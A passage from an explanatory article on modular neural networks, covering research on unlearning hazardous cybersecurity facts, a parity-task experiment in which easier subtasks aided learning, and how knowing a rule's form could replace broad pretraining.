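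Deleting knowledge from a large language model is harder. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity, and found that most of the training methods appeared to hide the facts instead of removing them.

### Extracting a module and building one

All of these specialists came from networks that had already learned a wide range of skills. They reduce the cost of running a model but not of pretraining it. Separating a skill from a trained network doesn't show that the skill could have been produced on its own.

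Michaud and colleagues found a task that networks learned more reliably when they were also trained on easier ones. The input is a string of 64 binary digits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of 16 particular digits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Of 40 networks trained only on this task, none learned it within 2 billion examples. Another 40 networks were also trained on four easier tasks, each of which applies the same rule to 4 of the 16 digits. Of these, 27 learned the full task, most within 200 million examples.

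The easier tasks probably helped because a network can solve each one first and then combine the four answers, instead of discovering all 16 digits at once. Networks with two hidden layers, which have room for both stages, learned the task much faster than networks with one. Language models may benefit from broad pretraining in a similar way, since a narrow skill can depend on simpler ones that appear in other kinds of text. The researchers stress that the task is contrived. Many specialized networks in real use, such as those in self-driving cars, don't need training on broad text.

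This experiment is more encouraging than it looks for anyone who wants to replace pretraining with modules, because broad training was necessary only for a learner that didn't know what kind of rule to look for. The task is hard for gradient descent, but a programmer who was told which digits matter could write it in one line. An agent that wasn't told, but suspected a rule of this form, could treat each example as an equation with 64 unknowns and solve for the digits with ordinary algebra. It would need fewer than a hundred examples, whereas 2 billion had not been enough in the experiment.

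This shortcut depends on knowing the form of the rule. Nobody knows the form of the rule that makes an email urgent or an experiment worth running, so an agent writing either skill would have no equations to solve. It would have to learn from examples or use what it learned in pretraining.
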